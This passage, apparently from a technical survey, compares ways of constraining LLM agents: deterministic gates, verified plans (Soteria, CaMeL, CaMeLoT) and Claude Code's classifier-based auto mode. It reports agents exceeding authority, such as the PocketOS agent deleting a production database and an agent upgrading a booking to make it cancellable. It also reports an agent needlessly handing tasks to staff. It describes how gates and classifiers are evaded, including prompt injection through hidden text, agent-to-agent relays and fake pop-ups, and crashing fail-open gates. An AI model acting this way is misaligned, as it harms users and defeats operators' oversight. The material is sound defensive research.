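| Changes to basic economy bookings | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage charges | 42 | 2 | 5% |

Like the cancellation gate, the baggage gate was deterministic, but 40 of its 42 rejections blocked a call that the correct solution needed. An operator who used the gate on the assumption that ordinary code is always correct would have made the agent worse at handling baggage.

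Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the 12-point gain. It was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate, but the drop was only 2 points, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. Removing any other gate, even the passenger gate, which had made no false blocks, raised the success rate by 3 to 6 points.

A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the original four gates. This result is less certain, because nobody has replicated it and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates rejected calls in 43 of the model's 250 attempts, which shows that it still attempted calls that violated the policy. On three tasks, the gates rejected calls and the model's results got worse.

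### When a gate helps

Reddy and colleagues found no benefit from gates in two further tests. The benchmark's retail tools already check many of the rules and return an error if a call breaks one. On eight retail tasks, success went from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. The difference could be chance, but a bug in a gate had also blocked some corrected requests. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use, a gate that checked whether the requested tool existed rejected nothing in 200 tasks.

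A gate therefore improves results only when the rule can be decided from the system's state, the tool would otherwise carry out a forbidden call, and the task is likely to lead the agent to make one. The gain also depends on how many such tasks a test contains. On eight airline tasks chosen for these failures, the improvement was 30 points.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports the same pattern with an independently built gate for the airline policy. The gate raised the success rate of a 235-billion-parameter agent from 39% to 54%, but had no effect on a 35-billion-parameter agent that already rarely broke the policy. A gate may therefore add less to average results as agents improve, but it may still be worth having if the rare violations are serious enough.

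Could the airline get the same benefit by giving the agent clearer instructions? Reddy and colleagues didn't test this, but Zhang and colleagues did on a different job. An agent ran a procurement project in which each step had to happen once, in the right order, unless the user cancelled it or asked for a repeat. They gave the larger agent increasing amounts of help and counted the projects it completed without a mistake:

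| Help given to the agent | Projects without a mistake |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 38% |
| An accurate checklist of finished and cancelled steps | 55% |
| An instruction each turn on what to do | 84% |
| The same instructions, plus a gate | 98% |

In one case the agent noted that the checklist showed a step as done, then did the step again. When the agent could reason before each turn, the last two conditions no longer differed significantly. Clear instructions can thus bring a capable agent close to a gate's average results, but they give no guarantee for any particular action.

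Zhang and colleagues also tried a benchmark in which the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when an action was due. The gate relied on a language model to make that judgement. Showing the agent its record worked at least as well as the gate, and the smaller agent did worse with the gate than with the conversation alone. A gate that enforces a mistaken interpretation stops the agent from correcting it.

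### Writing the rules

Hand-written gates become hard to maintain as the number of rules grows. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language for writing them. Each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule might check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm.

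A rule can also stop the action, replace it with a different one, or have a language model reconsider. Schneider's monitors cannot replace actions. Asking a model to reconsider makes the outcome depend on a model again, so an operator who wants a deterministic gate has to avoid that option.

In tests, Wang and colleagues' rules blocked over 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, adding milliseconds of delay. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the robots had a precision of 96% but missed 29% of the hazards.

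Conditions can be harder to define than they look. One of Wang and colleagues' examples checks whether a command is destructive, such as the standard command for deleting files. Schneider had warned that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one. The PocketOS agent deleted the database through a web request to the hosting company, so a rule that looked only for file deletion commands would have missed it. It is usually easier to put the gate next to the database, where all the ways of deleting it meet, than next to the agent.

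In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into candidate rules, then checked the rules for defects with ordinary code. For the airline, 37% of the 79 candidates had faults that would have kept them from working properly. One required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have got past the start. Another required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status.

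Some bad rules have no such visible defect. Yu, Kim and Choi found one by replaying conversations recorded before the gate existed. The rule would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in conversations that had gone well. Any operator with good logs can run this check before switching a gate on.

With the finished gate, the share of the airline agent's database changes that broke an encoded rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The 66.3% figure uses a stricter reading of the rule about customer confirmation, and a more lenient reading gives 36.8%. The agent also attempted 116 changes with the gate, compared with 353 without it.

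### Does authorization need a deterministic boundary?

Bhattarai and Vu argue that no amount of training can replace a gate. They are concerned with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. For example, a research paper might contain white text on a white background that tells the agent to email the user's private files to the attacker. Their argument has four steps:

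1. A model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as a single sequence of tokens.
2. Nothing in that sequence proves where a passage came from. An attacker can imitate the labels that mark trusted instructions.
3. A model trained to tell instructions from data therefore has to judge by content, and the attacker writes the content. Some text will get through.
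4. To guarantee that forbidden actions never happen, a component outside the model has to decide what is allowed.

They compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Filtering for suspicious words reduced these attacks, but the reliable remedy was to send commands and data to the database separately.

The third step is sound if an attacker can produce exactly the same tokens as a trusted instruction, since no function of the tokens could then tell them apart. But developers can prevent exact copies. Yu, Kim and Choi mention StruQ, which marks trusted instructions with reserved tokens. If software strips those tokens from all other text, the marks show which text is trusted, and the proof no longer applies. The model could still obey an unmarked instruction, and nobody can verify that it never will. The case for an outside gate therefore depends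 more on our inability to verify models than on the theorem.

The fourth step depends on the operator wanting a guarantee. An operator who can tolerate one forbidden action in ten thousand doesn't need a guarantee, as long as the rate stays at that level. Bhattarai and Vu reply that even a 5% success rate for attacks is not reassuring when a single success can leak a password. Their argument is convincing for a privilege as powerful as the PocketOS token, but much less so for the order of search results.

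Determinism alone also doesn't make the gate secure, since an attacker can fool a repeatable language model with the same wording every time. Bhattarai and Vu rule this out by requiring that the gate contain no language model. But even a simple program can be manipulated if it relies on what the attacker writes. For example, a customer can lie to get past a gate that accepts "illness" as the reason for cancelling, whereas lying doesn't affect a gate that reads the booking date from the database.

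Their theorem about the gate itself follows almost directly from its premises, that the checking program is correct and that every action passes through it. Making those premises true is the hard part of the engineering.

The guarantee doesn't cover harmful use of permitted actions, as Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge. Yu, Kim and Choi measured this on simulated banking tasks in which attackers tried to redirect payments. Their gate allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gate and never in 288 trials with it. In 8 of those trials, however, the agent sent the money the attacker had asked for to somebody the user had paid before, which the gate allowed even though the user hadn't requested the payment.

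The same rule refused a legitimate payment when the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. On tasks with no attack, the agent's success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

Information leaks are harder to control than payments. Whether a secret has influenced an email depends on what the email would have contained if the secret had been different, but a monitor can observe only what actually happened. Schneider points out that monitors can deal with this only by enforcing a stricter rule. Bhattarai and Vu do so by labelling documents and refusing to send confidential material to less trusted destinations unless someone explicitly releases it. This rule will sometimes block harmless messages. They aim for under 5% false blocks on typical work, but they report no experiment testing whether their design meets that target.

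### How gates fail

Someone has to decide in advance what happens if a gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open, so that an action goes ahead if the gate has an error. This prevented faulty gate code from causing false blocks in their experiment. In deployment, however, an attacker could get past the gate by crashing it, perhaps with a badly formed date in a request.

A gate that fails closed rejects the action instead. This works for the airline because staff can handle the booking. If the tank's gate fails, however, the baseline controller also has to take over the valve.

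In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advise basing access on permission rather than exclusion. Reddy and colleagues' gates instead allow any call that none of them rejects. If a supplier added a tool that cancelled several bookings at once, no gate would cover it and the agent could use it immediately. A list of permitted tools would block the new tool until somebody had reviewed it.

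A gate can also apply its rule correctly to outdated information. A booking that is 23 hours and 59 minutes old qualifies for free cancellation, but it may not qualify two minutes later, when the customer confirms. Booking.com's *Error handling* page for developers warns that eligibility and fees can change, and advises fetching the latest details before cancelling. The company's cancellation interface also returns an error if a request conflicts with a business rule. As with Shajari's checkpoint, the remedy is to check the rule and change the booking in a single transaction.

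Several agents can break a rule together even if each one obeys it. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One tries to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If their gates check the budget at the same moment, before either agent has spent anything, both gates approve. The agents then spend $105,000, an error that database researchers call write skew.

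More gates of the same kind wouldn't help. Schneider showed that several monitors together enforce only the combination of their separate rules. Here each rule limits one agent to $100,000, and none limits the total.

Under Sterling's solution, agents can only propose changes. A single component checks proposals one at a time against the whole budget, and only it can commit a change. If it approves the $45,000 request first, $55,000 remains, so it rejects the $60,000 one. Sterling proves that this design preserves the stated rules whatever the agents propose, but it will also enforce a badly written rule. The component doesn't compare how useful the purchases are, so if the $60,000 request arrives first, the $45,000 one is rejected.

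A single agent can cause the same problem over time. If the gate limits each payment to $50,000 but keeps no running total, the agent can make three payments of $45,000. The airline has a smaller version of this problem. If a customer complains about the same cancelled flight in two chats at once, each agent may find that nobody has issued a voucher yet. The gate can prevent a second voucher only if it approves and records the first in a single step.

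## Letting the model plan and code execute

A gate that checks one action at a time can judge each action correctly and still leave a passenger who is swapping bookings with no booking at all. It might let the agent cancel the old booking because it is less than a day old, then reject the new one because the passenger's card isn't in their profile.

A gate also can't make an agent finish what it started, as Schneider showed. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a company's security alerts. If the agent opens an incident ticket, it must later resolve the ticket or pass it to a response team.

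If the agent writes out its whole plan before acting, ordinary code can check the plan for both problems in advance. Schneider's limit on monitors applies to code that checks a program one step at a time as it runs. A plan checker can follow every path to its end, so it can find a path that opens a ticket and never closes it.

### How Soteria checks a plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that combines a plan checker with a gate. The paper uses the example of a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation.

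The operator first needs the airline's policy as logical formulas about sequences of tool calls. One rule is that the agent must check for flights already flown before it cancels:

∀ c: Cancel. ∃ c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c and c′.reservation = c.reservation and c′.result = true

Here c and c′ are calls, and c′ ≺ c means that c′ came earlier. The formula requires every cancellation to follow a check on the same reservation that found no flown flights. Other formulas trace where a value came from. For example, a refund amount must come from a lookup of the same reservation. Each tool also has a contract, which states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards.

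The model then writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a graph whose nodes are stages of the task. Each arrow between stages performs at most one action, and may carry a guard, a condition that decides whether the plan can go that way. The first plan in the example is:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel. Otherwise, refuse.

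This looks sensible, but it omits the check for flown flights. Soteria translates the plan for Dafny, a verifier that tries to prove statements about a program for all possible inputs. Dafny has to prove three things:

- Every call meets its tool's contract.
- The plan can't get stuck. If one guard covered bookings less than 24 hours old and the other covered those more than 24 hours old, a booking exactly 24 hours old would have nowhere to go.
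- Every path obeys every policy formula. To make this provable, the translation adds an imaginary log that records each call, its position in the sequence and its result.

On the path that cancels, the log contains a cancellation but no flown check, so the proof fails before any tool has run. Soteria returns the failed formula to the model, which tries again up to eight times. Ready-made sub-plans for common procedures, such as cancelling or refunding, help the model write plans that pass. Dafny verified 65 of 68 plans for airline tasks with these sub-plans and 38 of 60 without them.

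The same method could protect the passenger who wants to swap bookings. If the contract for a swap required it to end with either the new booking made or the old one unchanged, Dafny would reject a plan that cancels first and checks the card later. But the proof would assume that the booking tool meets its own contract. If somebody else took the last seat after the agent had cancelled, the passenger could still be stranded.

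The agent may depart from a proved plan, and some plans remain unproved after eight retries, so a monitor checks each proposed call during execution against the formulas and the calls made so far. If the agent tries to cancel before running the flown check, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing step. The agent also receives a simplified plan of the remaining steps, so it can run the check and then cancel.

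Normally, Soteria lets the agent take unplanned actions that break no rule, such as looking up a second reservation the customer mentions, so the agent holds the privilege subject to a gate. In strict mode, only the plan's next steps can run. This is closer to giving the privilege to a controller, although a model wrote the controller's program.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks such as editing documents. They ran each model with Soteria, with no safeguard and with each of three existing kinds of runtime check. With Soteria, no model broke a formula on any task. None of the alternatives kept more than 93% of the tasks in a benchmark free of violations. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed without a violation, first with the best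 alternative and then with Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The 100% conformance is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitor blocks the same violations that the scoring counts. The success rates are more informative, but they count a finished task as a failure if the agent broke a rule along the way. On Toolathlon, Opus finished 30.2% of tasks with no safeguard and 18.6% with Soteria. Many of the violations there were minor, such as not reading a file back after writing it. On the airline tasks, Opus did better with Soteria whether or not rule-breaking runs counted as failures. It finished 88% of those tasks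 with Soteria and at most 70% with any alternative.

Part of the improvement came from getting the agent to act when it should. On retail tasks that required a change to an order, Opus with no safeguard made the expected change only 57% of the time. It handed 23 tasks to staff, including one where 11 calls had already found everything it needed. With a plan that named the change, it made the change every time.

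It is unclear how much the proof itself contributes. Gemini completed 32% of airline tasks without a violation whether or not Dafny had checked its plan. Sub-plans raised this to 38%, and the monitor raised it to 62%. He and colleagues didn't test the monitor with an unproved plan, which would have shown whether the proof was necessary. AgentSpec, a monitor that doesn't use a plan, reached 36%, so having some plan seems to help an agent recover from a block. The advantage is less certain for GPT-5.4-mini. Over five runs with fewer planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%.

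Soteria writes a new plan after each message from the customer, so it costs more in conversations. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost about 12 cents instead of 3. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria more than halved the cost of running Opus.

### Rules that people still had to check

A language model drafted the formulas and tool contracts. People then compared the drafts with the policy clause by clause and wrote the missing formulas by hand. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. Later, while auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added others.

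At least one error remains in the formulas. Like the rewritten policy in the previous section, the cancellation formula allows any insured booking to be cancelled, whatever the customer's reason. A plan that made the same mistake would pass the proof and the monitor, and the scoring would count it as conforming. Manual review missed the error, and formal verification could not catch it because Dafny checks a plan only against the formulas it receives.

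Another case shows how permitted steps can add up to something the policy doesn't allow. An agent with no safeguard upgraded a customer's booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The benchmark marked this as correct. Soteria's monitor would have required a flown check first. But neither of its two cancellation formulas covers how a booking came to be in business class, and people can only write a rule against a workaround they have thought of.

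### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the data

Soteria mainly guards against an agent's own mistakes. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, guards against prompt injection. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its three parts:

- A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program. It never sees the data that the tools return.
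- A quarantined model reads untrusted text, for example to find an address in an email. It can't call tools.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and applies data-flow rules before each call.

Nikolaou and colleagues give an example in which the agent finds Bob's email address in a channel's messages and tells him about a meeting at 3 p.m. The program reads the messages, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the email. A hidden instruction to forward the company's files has no effect, because the program has no such step and nothing in the messages can add one. The attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. A data-flow rule that forbids emails to addresses from untrusted text can prevent this, but it will also block the legitimate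 request, since Bob's real address comes from the same messages.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, but the airline's users are its customers, and some will ask for forbidden cancellations. The airline would still need to include its cancellation rule in the interpreter's checks.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without data-flow rules to measure how planning in advance affects performance. On 112 tasks about maintaining industrial equipment, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the agent had committed to a program before seeing the data. Sometimes a tool's result revealed the need for an extra step that the program didn't include. In other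 runs, a tool returned data for a different period from the one requested, and the program continued anyway.

The data-flow rules can reduce task completion even more. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that four recent models using CaMeL completed 13 to 17 of 21 workplace messaging tasks without the rules and only 4 to 6 with them. Each model therefore lost at most 8 tasks to planning in advance and at least 9 to the rules.

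These losses vary too much between models and tasks to summarize in a single figure. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with optional attacks. On the travel tasks, CaMeL's success rate was 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3% with o4-mini-high. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. But none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. An operator should measure the loss on its own tasks before deciding whether the protection is worth it.

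### Several agents, whole plans and screens

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A database record contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent never read the record, but its program pasted the summary into a request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the outsider.

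Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and never with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so these attacks were too weak to show how much protection would help it. On the equipment tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by another 3.2 points. Its guarantee depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly, and the current version can miss cases where untrusted data decides which value a variable receives.

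CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before it runs, as Soteria does. It converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a tool that searches all possible paths, to look for violations. For the incident ticket, the rule is

AG(create ticket ⇒ AF(resolve or escalate))

where AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for the security agent, and CaMeLoT caught all of them. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, although the other six broke rules that CaMeL was never designed to express. When CaMeLoT finds a violation, it returns the offending path so that the model can repair the plan. It could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo in advance. Others depend on facts that aren't available until the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file,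 so the interpreter still has to check them.

Writing the program first is hardest when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie pop-up. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the system kept 57% of the agent's normal performance when one success in five attempts was enough, and 28% with a single attempt.

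The attacker still can't add steps, but can influence which branch the program takes. In one attack, an advertisement that looked like a cookie pop-up triggered the program's legitimate step for closing such pop-ups, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's website. So even when a trusted model wrote the program, the operator has to ask who controls the data that selects any branch containing a privileged action, such as deleting a database.

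### A small model that can only propose

In *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, İşcan (2026) tested a model whose proposals took effect only if separate code released them. The model had to read a written requirement and decide which sensor reading a machine should use and which direction counts as positive. A wrong sign could be serious because, for example, a level controller with its sensor's sign reversed would open the valve further as the tank filled.

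Ordinary code handled the requirements it could parse and sent the rest to a frozen model with four billion parameters, small enough to run locally. A gate released an answer only if fixed rules could derive both the sensor and the sign from the text. If a fact was missing, the system could ask the user one question. İşcan set the criterion for success before anyone wrote the 144 tasks, 48 of which had no correct answer.

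The model received 22 of the unanswerable tasks and made up a complete answer for 21 of them. The gate rejected all 21. The 83 answers it released were all correct. If the tasks were a random sample of real ones, the true error rate among released answers would be below about 3.5%, with 95% confidence. On later tasks outside the benchmark, one of 146 released answers was wrong.

This is good evidence for keeping release authority away from the model, but not for including the model. When İşcan replaced the model with a placeholder that proposed nothing, the gate released the same 83 answers. The gate also depended heavily on the simulated user, who always answered correctly. Only 13 of the 96 answerable requirements contained both facts, so at least 70 of the 83 releases relied on the user's answer. When İşcan supplied wrong answers, the gate released them in 169 of 431 cases. It could check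 an answer only against the text, which often had no information about the missing fact.

### Do intent, surroundings and motion need separate checks?

All of these designs check some things before execution and others during it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) argues that an agent needs three separate layers of checks because the necessary information arrives at three different times. Its example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three residents and bring water to those who need it.

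| Layer | What it checks | When the information exists |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the plan matches the request, and the caregiver may give it | Before the robot observes anything |
| Surroundings | Whether the rooms are open and conditions are ones the robot is approved for | After its sensors report, before it moves |
| Motion | Whether it keeps a safe distance and limits its force | While it moves |

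Each layer depends on what the previous layer has established. For example, the motion layer, which might use a barrier function, relies on the surroundings layer to have confirmed that conditions are suitable.

If the three layers do their jobs with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(all three succeed) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers succeeds on 0.99 of tasks, all three succeed on at least 0.97, because each layer fails on at most 1 task in 100 and so at most 3 in 100 can involve any failure. The worst case, 0.97, occurs when the failures never coincide. The figure would be 0.99³, or about 0.9703, if they were independent, and 0.99 if they always coincided. The bound therefore holds even if all three layers use the same language model and share its weaknesses. Shared weaknesses would be much more dangerous in two devices that each prevent an overflow, because an overflow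 requires both to fail and a shared weakness can make them fail together.

Bensalem and colleagues also mistakenly present an upper bound as a tighter lower bound. Their formula adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, but it counts as safe the cases in which all three layers fail. In their example, the formula gives 0.830, while the exact value from the same figures is 0.826. An operator should use the simple lower bound.

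Even the simple version needs three probabilities that are hard to measure. Each of an agent's steps depends on earlier ones, so standard statistical methods don't apply directly. A guarantee of 0.97 is also weak for a busy system, since it allows 30 unsafe tasks in every 1,000.

The argument for requiring three layers is that each check has to happen at a different time. Actions in the physical world are often irreversible, so the system must check intent before it observes anything. It can't check the surroundings until it has observed them, or the motion until the robot moves. On this argument, any design with fewer than three separately certified stages must omit a check, make it at the wrong time, or contain three stages that aren't labeled as such.

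The premise about intent is too strong. Irreversibility is a reason to check intent before acting, but reading a sensor usually changes nothing. The tank's controller could read the water level and then work in two stages. Before opening the valve, it would check both that the operator authorized the filling and that the tank is in a suitable condition. While the valve is open, it would monitor the level. A separate, earlier check of intent matters when the system has to act in order to observe, as when the robot must enter a room to find out whether the resident is resting.

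Software actions may need only one stage. A cancellation involves no motion, and whether the airline's policy allows it depends on the booking record, so nobody can check compliance before reading the record. A gate that reads the record, applies the policy and cancels the booking in a single transaction can enforce every condition that depends only on the record. Bensalem and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that motion can go wrong even in approved surroundings.

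The clause about stages in disguise also makes the claim almost impossible to disprove, since a single component that made all three checks at the right times would count as three layers. Separate layers do have a practical advantage, because an auditor can test each one and see which failed. But how many layers an operator needs depends on the action. For each condition that must hold, the operator can work out when the information needed to check it first becomes available and when the first irreversible step occurs, and put the check between them.

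## Model-based checks where no fixed rule decides

Code can't evaluate some conditions even with all the available information. The airline's gate could get almost everything it needed from its records, but it couldn't determine whether a customer was really ill. Other privileges depend mainly on similar judgments, such as whether an email misleads its reader, whether a deletion is what the user meant, or whether a request is an emergency.

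### Questions that code answers badly

Suppose the airline lets its agent email customers. The airline has cancelled a passenger's flight, so the passenger is entitled to a refund. The agent writes that the passenger's type of ticket is normally non-refundable and offers a voucher. Every statement is true, but the email wrongly suggests that the passenger can't get a refund. Code that compares the names, dates and amounts with the booking record would let it through. A rule against the word "non-refundable" would stop it, but would also stop the same sentence in an email to someone who had changed their mind about flying, where it wouldn't be misleading.

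Deletions raise a similar problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and it can exist on the user's computer, on a shared server, or both. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. A gate that blocked every deletion would prevent the agent from cleaning up at all, but one that allowed the deletion of any branch untouched for six months might let the agent destroy a colleague's work.

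Bensalem and colleagues describe a care-home robot that must not enter bedrooms during rest hours without an override. That rule keeps the robot outside even if a resident is choking. An exception for fall sensors wouldn't cover choking, and an exception for any loud noise would also let the robot in when a television was loud.

In all three cases, the programmer has to replace the real question with something code can measure. This works well when the measure closely matches the question. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a coded check on 9,930 shell commands. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. But a valid command may still be unwanted, like the one that deleted the PocketOS database.

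*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that people had written as instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An automatic classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in permission controls could enforce 16.6% of them. That estimate is probably much too high, because human annotators confirmed only about a third of the matches in a sample. The controls recognize commands, file paths and web domains, so they can't enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains. But even a rule like this may not need a model. An ordinary program can search a file for text that looks like a password, and an operator should try that before using a model.

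### The case for model judgment

A model can take account of facts and situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, whereas a fixed rule applies the same test until somebody rewrites it. For example, if the user said earlier that a colleague was still working on two branches, a model can connect that remark with an attempt to delete them.

OpenAI makes this argument about its own models. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) announced a new version of the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI wants them to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reasoning that a model fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate" if it follows instructions only literally.

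The Model Spec also limits the model's judgment. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it may not treat its prediction of what they will eventually want as a decision they have made. The model must also stay within firm boundaries, which OpenAI trains its models to respect, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The Spec therefore gives much less support to letting a model decide what it is authorized to do than to letting it interpret a request.

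Training is also weaker than enforcement. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI acknowledging that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Those are the cases for which an operator would want a model's judgment.

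The best argument for model judgment is that the realistic alternatives are often worse. A careful reviewer or a precise rule might do better than a model, but many Claude Code users had neither. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97% of these requests. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had also written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

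### A classifier that approves a coding agent's actions

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, leaves most of these decisions to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action. It became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, although some configurations, including one for health data, still started in manual mode.

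Ordinary code makes the easy decisions. It allows tools that can only read or search, and edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse. The classifier assesses most of the rest, including shell commands and requests to outside services, in two stages:

1. A quick filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
2. If the filter blocks an action, the model considers it again and reasons step by step before deciding.

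The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations because an agent might use them to talk the classifier into approving something. Removing the tools' output keeps hostile text in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. However, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or invented it.

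Anthropic tested the original version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unwanted actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose 20 of an agent's next 10,000 actions are unwanted. At these rates, the two stages together would miss about 3 of them and block 40 harmless actions. The quick filter alone would miss about 1 but block roughly 850 harmless actions, and many users would probably turn it off. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Those cases also include only unwanted actions that somebody noticed.

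The main reason to use a model here is to interpret the user's intent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, however, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes. The classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier changes, which the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

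Later tests produced better results. For the August report, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew that none of their real projects were at risk, which may have made them careless, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Apollo Research, a safety company, also attacked the classifier with artificial cases. The classifier's miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting.

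An outside evaluation found no successful prompt injections in 720 attempts against each of three Claude models using auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so we can learn little from this test about what the classifier added. The result is better evidence that newer models resist this kind of attack by themselves.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a less favourable result from a stress test that varied how many objects a request affected and how risky the environment was. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the others. Some of those actions fell under fixed rules that bypass the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the actions the classifier was meant to check. The test covered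 253 actions in scenarios built to be difficult, and another Claude model did the initial grading, so these figures don't predict the rate in ordinary use. However, they show that a classifier's miss rate can be several times higher for some kinds of request than for others, so an operator has to measure it for itself.

### Why a model should not do the arithmetic

Nguyen's *VerAct* reports a comparison over 28,080 episodes with four language models, which the abstract doesn't name. When the models checked their own actions, performance fell by 41%. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the errors and arithmetic mistakes for 33.5%. In the VerAct system, a model proposes each action and a symbolic checker applies formal rules to decide whether to allow it. This design completed 80.1% of episodes without breaking any constraint. Guardrails based on generated code succeeded in 15.4%.

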